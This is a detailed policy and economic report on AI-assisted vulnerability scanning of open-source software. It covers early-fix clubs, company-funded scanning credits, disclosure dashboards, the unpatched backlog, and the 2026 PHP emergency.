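A club has other incentives to return the fix. Doing so spares it from maintaining its own patched copies of hundreds of projects. Chainguard also has a reputation to protect, and has handed the last stage to Akrites so that no single seller controls it. Its *Summer of Clearinghouses* adds that clubs cannot trap their members, who can send their findings elsewhere and be free after one disclosure period. But outsiders lose the most from a long embargo, and they cannot put pressure on a club by leaving it.

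### Rules that would limit the harm

A maximum embargo would limit the harm most directly. It should be counted from when the first member can install the fix, because outsiders are at a disadvantage from then on, and it should end early if attackers start using the flaw. Athena's 30-day period is close to such a limit, but Chainguard describes it as the time members have the fix before disclosure, not as a deadline for publishing it, and lets the submitter choose the embargo. The Akrites announcement and open letter set no maximum. The drawback of a strict limit is that some members may need longer than a month to update old systems safely.

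A rule could also require clubs to return every fix to the original project. Red Hat has promised to submit the fixes it develops for Lightwell, and Akrites exists largely for this purpose. But a maintainer may reject a patch or never answer, so submitting one does not guarantee that the public gets it. A stronger rule would make the club publish the patch by the deadline whether or not the project has accepted it. Chainguard already promises this for flaws found only in old versions.

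Outsiders need figures to check whether a club keeps such promises. Saini asks for the time between a member receiving a fix and the fix appearing in the public code, and for the share of findings that lead to an accepted fix. No seller had published either figure when Saini wrote in July. That month, Chainguard promised to publish the share of its fixes that projects accept and its median time from finding to fix. It also warned buyers not to trust operators that boast about the size of their pool. Athena's page gives a count of 21,175 validated flaws but neither of the promised figures.

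Clubs could let maintainers join for free. Akrites already sends maintainers free reports about their own projects, but maintainers also build on other people's libraries, and no club appears to offer them free early fixes for those libraries. Free membership would cost a club little revenue, though each extra member would slightly raise the risk of a leak. Athena accepts applications from people who find flaws and submit them to the club, so a maintainer could try to join that way, but would first have to pay to scan for flaws.

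## Free and subsidized access from AI companies

AI companies give some maintainers free scans. Since April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have promised defenders more than $1.1 billion in free or discounted use of their models and related support. Google, Microsoft and GitHub, where most open-source developers share their code, also check some projects for free.

| Program | What the company gives | Who can receive it | Duration and conditions |
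|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, Google (2016) | Continuous automated testing | Critical open-source projects | Has run for ten years |
| Project Glasswing, Anthropic (April 2026) | Up to $100 million in credits, $4 million in cash | Credits: approved partners. Cash: open-source foundations | Planned to last several months |
| Patch the Planet, OpenAI (June) | Security engineers' time, credits, ChatGPT Pro subscriptions | Open-source projects, by application | Engineers first agree on the work with maintainers |
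| Defender Advantage Fund, Anthropic (August) | $35 million in credits | Organizations that help maintainers | Begins with a few large pilot grants |
| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, OpenAI (September) | $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support | Essential services, local governments, small banks, nonprofits, maintainers | OpenAI wants recipients to use it within six months |
| OSS Scanner, Anthropic (October) | Free repeated scans | Established, important open-source projects | Projects can pause or leave |
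| GitHub and Microsoft pilot (November) | Checked reports with suggested fixes | Six open-source projects | Trial |

Zemlin explains that $2.5 million of Anthropic's $4 million in cash went to Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation. The $100 million in credits was for Glasswing's partners. Fortune (2026) reported that the organizations admitted alongside the launch partners could scan their own systems as well as open-source code. So some of the credits may have protected private code at companies that could easily have paid.

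The Defender Advantage Fund supports only open-source software. Anthropic wants recipients to patch flaws in widely used projects, automate scanning and patching in ways others can copy, and redesign programs to resist whole classes of attack. On August 21 the company promised to name the first recipients within weeks, but it does not appear to have done so by early December.

OpenAI's $1 billion is harder to interpret. It covers training and technical support as well as use of the models, and OpenAI has not said how much is for each. "Subsidized" may also mean that some recipients pay a reduced price. The offer also covers water companies, electricity grids and community banks, so open-source maintainers could receive only a small share.

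Neither company appears to have published how much of its credits recipients have used. If each company's offer were divided equally, Glasswing's roughly 200 partners and Daybreak's 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces would each receive about $500,000.

### What credits are worth

Companies state the value of their credits at list prices. The list price of Anthropic's strongest security model has fallen by about two-thirds since April. If Anthropic accepts old credits at new prices, a partner that waited until November to use its credits could buy about three times as much scanning as in April.

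Credits usually cost the giver less than their list price. If computing costs Anthropic a quarter of what it charges, which is only a guess, the $35 million fund would cost it less than $9 million when processors are idle. The cost could approach $35 million if all processors were busy or if recipients would otherwise have bought the scans.

Credits are worth as much to a recipient as the cash it would accept instead, and that amount depends on how many credits it can use. In the worked example based on the OpenBSD campaign, one thorough search costs about $6,400 at Mythos 5.2's price and finds 36 real flaws. People then need 160 hours to review the findings and 576 hours to repair the flaws. A project whose volunteers can spare 736 hours a year can therefore handle the results of one such search a year.

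Suppose an AI company gives that project $100,000 in credits for a year. The volunteers use $6,400 and repair 36 flaws, and the other $93,600 expires. Using all the credits on searches would take them about 11,500 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Unused credits cost the company nothing, and if computing costs it a quarter of the list price, it spends $1,600 on the gift it announced as $100,000.

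With $100,000 in cash, the project could repair 45 flaws without any unpaid work. It would spend about $8,000 on scanning and $92,000 on hiring people at $100 an hour to do the rest.

Credits cannot pay those wages, so a maintainer who needs to earn a living still has to take other work, however much free scanning the project receives. Under the example's assumptions, a balanced gift would include about $11.50 in cash for every dollar of credits, while Glasswing offered 4 cents. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic because many of its partners already employ engineers who can act on the findings, though volunteer projects usually don't.

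At $100 an hour, the $4 million in cash could pay for the review and repair of about 2,000 flaws, if the scans were free and the foundations spent it on nothing else. Apache's share also has to support computer infrastructure and community operations, according to Preset, a data software company. Preset reported that news of the donation "landed with a thud" among open-source developers. In March, before Glasswing, the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Maintainers were to use that money for triage and repairs.

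Credits become more useful if models do some of the volunteers' work. If AI-written patches cut the time for each repair from 16 hours to four, the same volunteers could repair about 87 flaws a year instead of 36. They would use more than twice as many credits on searches, and writing the patches would use more. A company that wants recipients to use its credits therefore also has a reason to help with repairs.

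### Models, findings or finished repairs

A maintainer may receive access to a model, a list of flaws or a repair that is nearly ready to release. These forms of help leave the maintainer with very different amounts of work.

| Form of help | Who runs the search | Who checks the findings | Who prepares the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a model, as in Glasswing | Recipient | Recipient | Recipient |
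| Findings only, as in OSS Scanner | AI company | Maintainers | Maintainers, sometimes with a suggested patch |
| Reviewed findings with repairs, as in Patch the Planet | AI company and its partners | Security engineers | Security engineers, with the maintainers' approval |

Access to the model gives the recipient the most control. A maintainer can scan again after every change and use the model to test a possible fix. Access also carries the greatest risk of misuse, because someone who has it can try to use the model to develop an attack. Anthropic argues that this risk is much lower if users receive only a patch or a security alert.

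OSS Scanner gives projects only the findings. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company found more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities in six months but could review only about 6,000 by hand. Maintainers of projects that join the service get the model's reports directly, without waiting for manual review. The reports include instructions for reproducing each flaw and sometimes a suggested patch.

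An early test suggests that most of the serious reports are accurate. Pogorelec's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) says that security testers examined 97 findings from 48 projects, all rated high or critical by the scanner. Anthropic's standard for disclosure was met by 85 of them, 11 were real but duplicated other findings or known problems, and one was wrong. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, said Anthropic's reports were as good as reports from people, and sometimes better. Arapov especially valued reports that included a working exploit, because an engineer could confirm the flaw immediately.

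Even accurate reports create a lot of work. Reviewing the 97 findings at four hours each would take 388 hours, with only 48 of those spent on the duplicates and the false alarm. Repairing the other 85 flaws at 16 hours each would take 1,360 hours. The test left out less serious findings, which may be less reliable. Anthropic also warns that reports can overstate a flaw's severity or be wrong about what a program is meant to protect against.

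Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends the service for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. This is sensible, but it excludes many of the projects that need help most. Anthropic also tends to reject new projects and prefers software that many others depend on or that handles data from untrusted sources. Maintainers who join can tell the scanner what to test and how to rate severity. Unreviewed findings have no 90-day publication deadline, though one may begin if Anthropic later confirms a flaw.

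Patch the Planet offers much more labor. OpenAI's main partner is Trail of Bits, the security firm whose employee compared Claude's pricing to a menu without prices. Trail of Bits engineers reproduce each suspected flaw, remove duplicates, reassess the severity and write patches in the form the maintainers prefer, and the maintainers decide what to accept. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) says Trail of Bits committed its entire security research organization to the first round, which covered 19 projects, including curl, Python and Go. Two other security firms, HackerOne and Calif, help with triage and disclosure.

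The program has since grown to 70 codebases. Trail of Bits lists 2,036 reported bugs. Projects have accepted fixes for 466 of them, and another 213 have a proposed fix awaiting a decision. The remaining 1,357 have neither, although some may need no fix, since the total includes reports closed during triage. Expert engineers and free patches have helped, but fewer than a quarter of the reports have led to an accepted fix so far.

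### The GitHub and Microsoft pilot

GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, ran a pilot to test how much checking AI findings need before they are useful to maintainers. Microsoft's tool, MDASH, uses teams of AI agents to look for flaws and test whether an attacker could exploit them (DiMolfetta, *Microsoft brings AI vulnerability-hunting tool to government cloud*, 2026). The tool produced thousands of raw findings. Staff reduced these to 99 private reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, 2026).

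The Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒 describes the process in *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026). After the first scan, GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then checked by hand that the remaining problems were real and worked out a fix for each, which took about two days per project. By November 15, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws and released 14 of the fixes to users. By comparison, maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported by early November.

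These rates are not a fair test of the two approaches. Microsoft and GitHub chose six projects that GitHub's security fund had already supported, so their maintainers were probably active and easy to reach. Anthropic sent reports to 680 projects, many of them recently. Still, the pilot is good evidence that active maintainers will act quickly on a modest number of checked reports.

The manual checks took less time than they saved. If one researcher spent two eight-hour days on each of the six projects, the checks took 96 hours. If all seven researchers did, they took 672 hours. At $100 an hour, that is about $100 to $680 per report. A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing program in the pilot, said that reading and understanding a security report used to take half an hour to an hour. At that rate, if there were only 2,000 raw findings, reading them all would have taken the projects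 at least 1,000 hours.

Almost nine in ten findings were useful in the OSS Scanner test, but that figure isn't directly comparable with MDASH's. Anthropic's testers examined only findings rated high or critical, while MDASH's raw total included duplicates and may have included many minor problems. Projects that can cope with OSS Scanner's reports may not need extra review, but a maintainer with two free hours a week may not read the reports at all without it.

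### Work that remains after the credits expire

Some help remains useful after the free access ends. Trail of Bits engineers used OpenAI's models to build a fuzzing lab in less than a day, a job they estimated would normally take several weeks. Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of altered inputs to see which ones make it fail. A project with such a lab can rerun its tests on ordinary computers after each change, without more tokens from OpenAI.

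Tools can also be public goods. GitHub publishes an AI agent that anyone can use to find flaws, and *How we found 24 Android vulnerabilities* (Stubbings, 2026) explains how to run it on other apps. The instructions cost nothing to share, but users still need a model and the computing power to run it.

Anthropic has tried to rule out some flaws altogether. It reports in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude wrote computer-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. Someone first states a property exactly, such as that no input can make the program read memory it should not. Claude then writes a proof that the code has this property, and a separate program checks every step. Claude sometimes had to patch bugs before it could complete a proof.

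A correct proof rules out a particular kind of flaw for every input it covers, whereas a scan that finds nothing may have missed a flaw. For example, one of Anthropic's proofs shows that certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not cover larger inputs or other kinds of mistake. People still have to decide whether the property is the right one to prove.

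The change in cost is large. Experts spent 20 person-years verifying the core of the operating system seL4, far more than a volunteer project could spare. If models can do similar work for ordinary libraries, credits may be worth more to maintainers than the earlier example suggests, because a successful proof does not give them another report to handle. However, maintainers would have to update the proofs when the code changes, which could make them partly dependent on free computing again.

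### Arguments for relying on AI companies

AI companies can act quickly. After attacks on US water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, access and technical help. OpenAI says their teams found and patched flaws while the water systems kept running. A public grant program might have taken longer to provide help. AI companies can also start scanning with a new model before they sell it, which gives maintainers a head start.

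AI companies can scan software more cheaply than their customers can, because they pay only for computing, while customers pay a price meant to cover development as well. They also know how to run long searches with their own models. These are strong arguments for having AI companies do the scanning, but weaker ones for having them do the repairs, where they have no special advantage over maintainers or independent engineers who know the code.

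AI companies have their own reasons to protect open-source software. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026) describes an attack on the JavaScript library Axios that affected a developer tool OpenAI used. The attack could have let criminals misuse the certificate that Mac computers use to recognize OpenAI's software. Like the cloud company in the earlier example, an AI company may pay for some protection out of self-interest, but it has less reason to continue once its own risks are low.

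### Who chooses, and what happens afterwards

A company that pays for free scans also chooses who gets them. Patch the Planet began with some of the world's best-known projects. Two of the six projects in the Microsoft pilot, AutoGPT and FastMCP, are tools for building AI systems. Someone trying to protect hospitals might have put other projects first. Anthropic publishes its criteria for OSS Scanner, including a project's age, number of users and importance to security, but its staff make the final decision. An old image decoder inside millions of routers could do badly on such criteria if nobody knows how many products contain it.

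Deadlines can also leave recipients too little time to fix the flaws they find. OpenAI wants recipients to use its $1 billion by about March 2027, because it expects attackers to gain similar abilities soon. If that is right, help in 2028 may come too late. But at $6,400 per thorough search, as in the earlier example, $1 billion would buy about 156,000 searches. Reviewing and repairing what they found, at 736 hours per search, would take about 115,000 people working full time for six months. A smaller sum spread over several years might protect recipients more, since maintainers keep adding code and new flaws with it.

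Google's OSS-Fuzz shows that a company can sustain a free service for a decade. In October, Anthropic launched its Cyber Mission, which includes OSS Scanner, and described the mission as a long-term commitment. In the same announcement, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had found many vulnerabilities but had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. But maintainers cannot force a company to keep scanning, and Anthropic says that how often it repeats scans will depend partly on demand.

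Free credits may also attract future customers. OpenAI lets Patch the Planet projects use their credits for general development and release preparation as well as security. A project that relies on them every day may later have to pay the list price or rebuild its tools for another model. It can limit this risk by using software that works with several models, but somebody has to maintain that software.

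Companies also gain publicity. Microsoft, for example, announced a new version of its security model at the same time as the pilot's results. The publicity does not make the fixes less useful, and a company might give far less if it had to give anonymously. But it may lead companies to prefer work that makes a good announcement, such as finding thousands of flaws, over paying a maintainer to spend a tedious month testing old repairs.

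### What the companies disclose

In June, the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, asked AI companies to disclose figures on the kinds of flaws they found, the security of different types of projects and programming languages, the cost of finding flaws, and how often they contacted maintainers. It argued that companies could combine and anonymize this information without revealing any flaw before the usual 90 days had passed.

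At the time, Anthropic had revealed the details of only 27 of the 1,611 entries on its public list. That number alone is weak evidence of secrecy, because Glasswing was two months old and most of the disclosure periods had not ended. The request for combined figures is better justified, because governments and foundations were already deciding what to fund and could have used information about costs without knowing where any particular flaw was.

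By November 2, Anthropic's disclosure dashboard had 7,349 entries, with severity ratings from the model, outside reviewers and maintainers where available. It separately counted 1,862 findings that outside firms had reviewed before maintainers received them and 3,225 that Anthropic had sent directly. Nearly two-thirds of these reports were therefore sent without an independent check, although some maintainers had asked to receive them that way.

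Each entry contains a hash, a short code computed from the details of a finding. Anthropic publishes the hash first and the details later, so anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the company has not changed the details. A hash cannot show whether a flaw is real or how many others the model missed.

Trail of Bits lists individual issues from Patch the Planet and links to many of the proposed fixes, and GitHub has published the results of the Microsoft pilot. But AI companies do not appear to publish the number of credits used, the cost of scanning each project or the hours maintainers spend on reports. A funder would need those figures to decide whether to pay for another scan or another maintainer.

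The Atlantic Council also warned AI companies against using open-source projects as testing grounds and then using the findings to win business customers. OSS Scanner partly addresses this concern, since maintainers choose whether to receive unreviewed reports. But a project that leaves the service can still receive reports through Anthropic's normal disclosure process, and the company does not need permission to scan public code.

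Scanning less would not necessarily be safer, because an attacker might find a flaw that a company chose not to look for. More usefully, the council noted that recent attacks had targeted maintainers' accounts and the systems they use to release software, which searching the code for flaws may not protect. A company with engineers to spare could help secure those systems without sending the maintainers more bug reports.

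## Why finding flaws does not get them fixed

Free scans have produced far more suspected flaws than patches. Anthropic counts how many findings from its scans of open-source software reach each step of the repair process, which shows where findings get stuck. It last updated the count on November 2, 2026, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) still cited those figures on November 30. The PHP emergency of October 2026 helps explain why findings get stuck, because PHP's developers had noticed one of the flaws two years earlier.

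### From suspected flaw to patch

The table shows the counts on Anthropic's dashboard in May and November. Each percentage is a share of the row above.

| Step | May 22 | Share | November 2 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models suspected a flaw | 23,019 | | 37,966 | |
| Outside firms reviewed it | 1,900 | 8.3% | 6,376 | 16.8% |
| The firms confirmed it | 1,726 | 90.8% | 6,009 | 94.2% |
| Anthropic reported it to maintainers | 1,596 | 92.5% | 5,087 | 84.7% |
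| Maintainers replied | 1,451 | 90.9% | 3,635 | 71.5% |
| Maintainers released a patch | 97 | 6.7% | 629 | 17.3% |

Maintainers have patched 12.4% of the 5,087 findings that Anthropic reported. Dividing the last November figure by the first gives only 1.7%, because the first figure counts candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before anyone has checked it. Anthropic has not reported most candidates to maintainers.

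The rows also count different groups of flaws. Only 1,862 of the reports came from the 6,009 findings that outside firms had confirmed, and Anthropic sent the other 3,225 to maintainers without that check. It had therefore reported 31% of the confirmed findings, not the 85% that the table seems to show. The last row can also include flaws that maintainers fixed without replying.

That leaves 4,147 confirmed findings that Anthropic had not reported. Some duplicate known flaws, and others fall outside what a project treats as a security problem. But Anthropic says many are waiting because it and its partners lack the capacity to report them. So part of the backlog is at the AI company, before any volunteer gets involved.

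Another 28,365 candidates had neither received outside review nor gone to maintainers. At the four hours per review assumed earlier, checking them all would cost about $11 million. If nine in ten were real, repairing them at 16 hours each would cost another $41 million. The total is about half the value of the credits Anthropic promised to Glasswing's partners. This estimate is probably too high, since the candidates include duplicates and minor bugs that nobody needs to repair urgently. But even half the work would take one person about 130 years full-time, and much of it would fall to people who already know the code.

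Some of the reports were too recent for anyone to have acted on them. Anthropic also misses some patches, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without publishing an advisory and the company then has to search for the change itself. Neither problem explains the whole shortfall. Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports by May 22, and by November 2 all of them were more than five months old, well past the usual 90 days. Even if all 629 patches were for those reports, the patches would cover only 39% of them. Missed patches and duplicate reports could raise that share, but probably not to near 100%.

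Since May, outside firms have more than tripled the number of findings they have reviewed, and the number of patches has grown more than sixfold. But over those 23 weeks, there were about 149 new reports a week and only about 23 new patches, and the number of reported findings with no known patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. At that pace, patching them all would take almost four years even if Anthropic sent no more.

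The pace of repair has not picked up either. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noted that the dashboard showed 421 patches in late August. That means maintainers had released about 24 a week since May. From then until November they released about 21 a week, while the number of reports more than doubled. Patches for the newest reports may still come, but we would also expect this pattern if maintainers were already doing as much as they could.

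Maintainers now answer a smaller share of reports, perhaps because Anthropic has become less selective about whom it contacts. In May, Anthropic sent unreviewed findings only to maintainers who had asked for them, and people who ask for reports tend to answer. By November it had contacted 680 projects, up from 281.

### Disputes over the count

VulnCheck, the firm that tracks attacks and employs Garrity, presents the results as much worse. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic has recorded 217 fixes from 37,966 findings, including only 15 fixes since September. VulnCheck took its numbers from Anthropic's list of individual findings, but the total number of fixes on the dashboard rose by 208 over roughly the same period. Anthropic names a flaw on the list only after its disclosure period ends, which may explain much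 of the gap. Comparing fixes with all 37,966 candidates is also unfair to maintainers, who have seen fewer than one in seven of them.

The criticisms about duplicate reports are stronger. VulnCheck found about 1,654 entries that Anthropic had marked as duplicates. Anthropic admits that it reported many duplicates to maintainers before it noticed, so some volunteers had to deal with the same flaw twice. The 94.2% confirmation rate also counts duplicates as real, so it can rise without the reports becoming more useful.

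Claude also rates flaws as more serious than maintainers do. Garrity reports that, among findings both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. A maintainer who has time for only one repair this week and trusts Claude's rating may therefore fix the wrong flaw. Garrity also found that maintainers had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them. This will happen more often the longer findings wait for review.

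VulnCheck attributes 442 CVEs to Anthropic and knows of attacks using two of them, or about 0.5%, compared with about 1% of all vulnerabilities cataloged in 2025. The rate could be lower because Anthropic tends to find flaws attackers don't want or because maintainers fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, but the count isn't enough to tell which.

### How PHP's repair stalled

PHP is a programming language that may run up to 70% of the world's websites. The PHP Foundation, the nonprofit behind it, has one full-time employee, its executive director Elizabeth Barron, according to Reuters' *PHP foundation 'under-funded' with one full-time staff member, director says* (2026). The foundation also has 14 contractors, most of them part-time, and its board members are unpaid.

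In 2024 PHP had its first outside security audit in years, paid for by a German government agency. The auditors spent two months and found 27 problems, 17 of which affected security. The budget covered only the most critical parts of the code, according to the PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results*. The developers fixed all 27 problems.

While fixing one of those problems, a developer working for the foundation noticed signs of another flaw, in a part of PHP that nearly every visit to a website uses. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), somebody suggested that an attacker might be able to exploit the flaw, but nobody found a way, and the team gave priority to problems with clearer consequences.

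The security team drafted several repairs, and *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) describes their drawbacks. One would have broken existing programs, another would have given attackers a new way to make servers stop responding, and a third would have required changes to thousands of extensions written by other people. The team decided by consensus and feared releasing the wrong repair. Few developers knew that part of the code well enough to help, and they had other work. Work on the repair stalled and restarted for months.

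In early 2026 the foundation had PHP scanned with Claude Mythos through Alpha-Omega. In its account, the foundation does not credit that scan with showing how dangerous the flaw was. The security firm Calif began a new audit on July 30 as part of OpenAI's free program for open-source projects. On August 11 a Calif researcher reported that attackers could use the flaw to take control of servers, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. Two weeks later Wiz, a cloud security company, reported another way to exploit it.

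The repair became the foundation's top security priority. Several people worked on it full time, eventually through nights and weekends, and the team planned to release it on October 22 with a fix for a second critical flaw. The foundation calls the earlier delay "a structural failure" and blames both how the security team made decisions and the team's lack of resources.

### The leak and the shutdowns

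The two flaws stayed secret until October 20, when their identifiers began circulating online. The foundation moved the release of the patches forward by one day, but did not release them immediately because the distributors that package PHP for users had not finished their work. EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) reports that a volunteer, Ondřej Surý, prepared installable packages.

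That evening Calif published a video of a working attack by mistake. It deleted the video, but copies spread. Greig (2026) writes in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that people then posted several supposed exploits, but the foundation found none that worked.

Early on October 21, before the official release, Chainguard published software containing the fix. It had received the patch in advance so that its customers could update as soon as the news was public. The foundation objected that attackers could study the fix while everyone else was still waiting. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the decision by citing reports of exploits. In *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, Barnes (2026) considers those reports unconvincing. If they had been right, early release would have protected some customers, but one company would still have made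 that choice for all PHP users, most of whom were not its customers.

PHP released the patches later that day, and governments and companies took websites offline while they installed them. Greig counts hundreds of these sites, but Scribner (2026) writes in *Black October* that dozens went offline briefly. Cloudflare recorded millions of attempted attacks. Barron told Reuters that the foundation had no evidence of successful attacks before the flaws became public or on patched sites.

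### What more money would have changed

Paying for more scans would probably have changed little. A developer had already noticed the flaw in 2024 without AI, but the team lacked proof that it was dangerous. Wiz's researchers, quoted in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026), say that demonstrating an attack was close to the limit of what people could do, and that AI made it much easier. Calif reported its attack 12 days after starting its audit. If somebody had paid for the same work in April, and the models of that month were good enough, the foundation might have had proof four months earlier. But AI companies restrict access most tightly for exploit development, so a maintainer with money but no approval could not have bought that work.

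A paid engineer would have helped more directly. At $100 an hour, one full-time engineer costs about $200,000 a year and could have built and tested the rival repairs without putting them aside for other work. From August 11, the team needed 71 days to finish a repair that had stalled for much longer, and the foundation says it could not have put several people on it full time without its funding. But somebody who understood the code would have been hard to find in 2024, and training a new person could have taken many months. The engineer would also have had to present the finished repairs to a team that could not agree on one.

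A better decision process would have required few resources. The security team is now changing its rules so that a majority can decide, and the foundation says its leaders would hear much sooner about a serious flaw whose repair had stalled. But requiring consensus had given some protection to people whom a bad choice would hurt, including the developers who wrote those thousands of extensions. A vote would have produced a decision, though every option would still have caused some harm.

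Money could have made the decision easier, though. If 2,000 extensions had each needed four hours of changes, paying their developers $100 an hour would have cost $800,000. These numbers are guesses, and somebody would still have had to find the developers and coordinate a secret change. But the disagreement was partly about who would do unpaid work, even though it looked like one about engineering.

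Lack of money and the need for consensus are hard to separate as causes because the team got proof of an attack, extra staff and help from several companies all in the summer of 2026. With more money, the team might have finished three repairs but released none because it still needed consensus. Majority voting might have let it choose a repair, but without more staff it might not have been able to test it properly. The foundation asks companies for sponsorship in the same post, so it has a reason to stress money, which makes its criticism of its own decisions more believable. The cheapest improvement would probably have been to give one person the authority to set a deadline. But in 2024 that person might sensibly have set a distant one, since there was no known attack and other flaws were waiting.

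### How much work reaches maintainers

PHP's security team published 15 vulnerabilities between July 1 and mid-October and closed another 106 reports, according to Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*. The closed reports described things that were not vulnerabilities, repeated earlier reports or described flaws the team could not reproduce. About 12% of the reports led to a published vulnerability, close to the 15% at curl. At four hours each, the 106 closed reports would have taken the team about 28 hours a week. The team turns some rejected reports into general improvements, so part of that time was useful.

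A backlog remains. Daubois writes that ruling out a crash nobody can reproduce takes as long as confirming a real bug. People who find bugs with AI can prevent some of this waste by testing their findings on an ordinary copy of PHP before reporting them. The team also uses OpenAI's Daybreak Red to check reports and group those with the same cause, but a person makes every decision.

Maintainers have to fit security reports in with the rest of their work. Barron told Reuters that PHP receives nearly twice as many proposed code changes as a year earlier, with no similar increase in the number of contributors. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that six authors writing for the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, see the same problem across open source. They accept that AI-written contributions may get better, but a person still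 has to read each one before it enters the official version, and better contributions do not give that person more time.

The work also depends on how many reports a project has already dealt with. Nearly all the serious findings in the early test of Anthropic's OSS Scanner were real. But according to VulnCheck, curl's maintainers decided that 19 of 34 published reports from the scanner were not vulnerabilities. Some of the 19 may have been ordinary bugs worth fixing. People have searched curl more thoroughly than most software, so a new scan has fewer real vulnerabilities to find and a larger share of its results will be doubtful.

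In May, Anthropic reported that several maintainers were short of time and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly. The company now says it will agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many findings. That is considerate, but an attacker might discover a flaw while the finding waits in a queue.

### Whether AI can write the patches

Anthropic now includes a suggested patch in its flaw reports when its tools can produce one. The best evidence that such patches save time comes from companies fixing their own code. In the three weeks after Claude Security became available in May, its users patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with Claude Opus 4.7, or about 700 a week. That is roughly 30 times the rate at which maintainers have patched the flaws Anthropic reported to them.

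The comparison exaggerates what AI can do for volunteers. The companies chose when to scan, and their flaws may have been easier to fix. Anthropic's simpler explanation is that a company can change its own code immediately, while a fix to open-source software usually has to go through volunteers and coordinated disclosure. Unlike a volunteer maintainer, an engineer at a bank who accepts a suggested patch is paid to test it and knows which programs depend on that code.

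Google's CodeMender, an early AI patching tool, contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025, some to programs with as many as 4.5 million lines of code. Current models could presumably write far more, but the number a project accepts would still depend on how many its maintainers can review. Even the patches that engineers prepare in OpenAI's Patch the Planet program have had to wait for maintainers' decisions.

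How much time a patch saves probably depends on how many reasonable repairs there are. If a program reads one item past the end of a list, there may be one obvious correction, and the maintainer can check it in minutes. In PHP's case, a model that drafted all three repairs overnight would have saved some programming but left the team with the same argument. It could have helped more by testing each repair against thousands of extensions and listing the extensions that broke. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how often AI removes this kind of obstacle.

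AI can also add to the repair work, because each patched library requires new releases of the products that contain it. Zorz points out that when components depend on each other, these releases have to happen in sequence, however quickly a model writes the original patch.

### Shorter deadlines

In November, Anthropic decided to give maintainers less time to fix flaws before it discloses them. The usual 90 days will drop to 30 for high and critical flaws and 45 for others, starting with flaws that Anthropic reports from January 1, 2027 (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). Anthropic made the change because AI makes it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw (Zorz, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, 2026). Two teams reported the same PHP problem on the same day, which supports this argument.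 An attacker with a similar model might have found it soon after.

The average time to patch a serious flaw was probably longer than the two weeks calculated in May, so 30 days may be less generous than it looks beside that figure. The calculation included only flaws that maintainers had already patched, which were 75 of 530 at the time, and most of the difficult repairs were still unfinished.

A volunteer with five free hours a week has about 21 hours in 30 days, which is enough to review and repair one flaw under the assumptions used earlier. The average project on Anthropic's list has received more than seven reports, although not all at once. The PHP repair took 71 days from the first report of an attack, even with several people working on it full time, so it would have missed a 30-day deadline by almost six weeks.

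Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* lets maintainers who are making progress ask for another 14 days, and Anthropic may allow more time for an exceptionally complex repair. If nobody answers within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator, but it will still publish at the deadline. For an abandoned library, that means warning users about a flaw that nobody is going to fix. Companies that can replace the library benefit from the warning, but publishing the flaw also endangers any company that doesn't know it uses the library.

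After a patch appears, Anthropic generally waits another 30 days before publishing full technical details. A shorter deadline gives maintainers a reason to hurry but doesn't free up time for them to work on the fix. It would be safer for the company or someone else to offer to pay for help when a deadline is approaching and the maintainers have no time.

### When a free patch does not reach users

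PHP's patches were free to everyone, but they covered only versions 8.2 and later. According to Krebs, the flaws affected every version since 5.4. Anyone still running an older version had to upgrade, find a patch elsewhere or accept the risk.

Many people were in that position. Greig cites a count by VirusTotal, a Google-owned security service, that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them, or 15%, used a version that no longer receives updates. Only 85,000 ran the newest releases available before the emergency. Some of the servers at these addresses may not have been open to attack. The true share of outdated systems may be higher, because some servers hide their version number. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable PHP systems might never get a patch.

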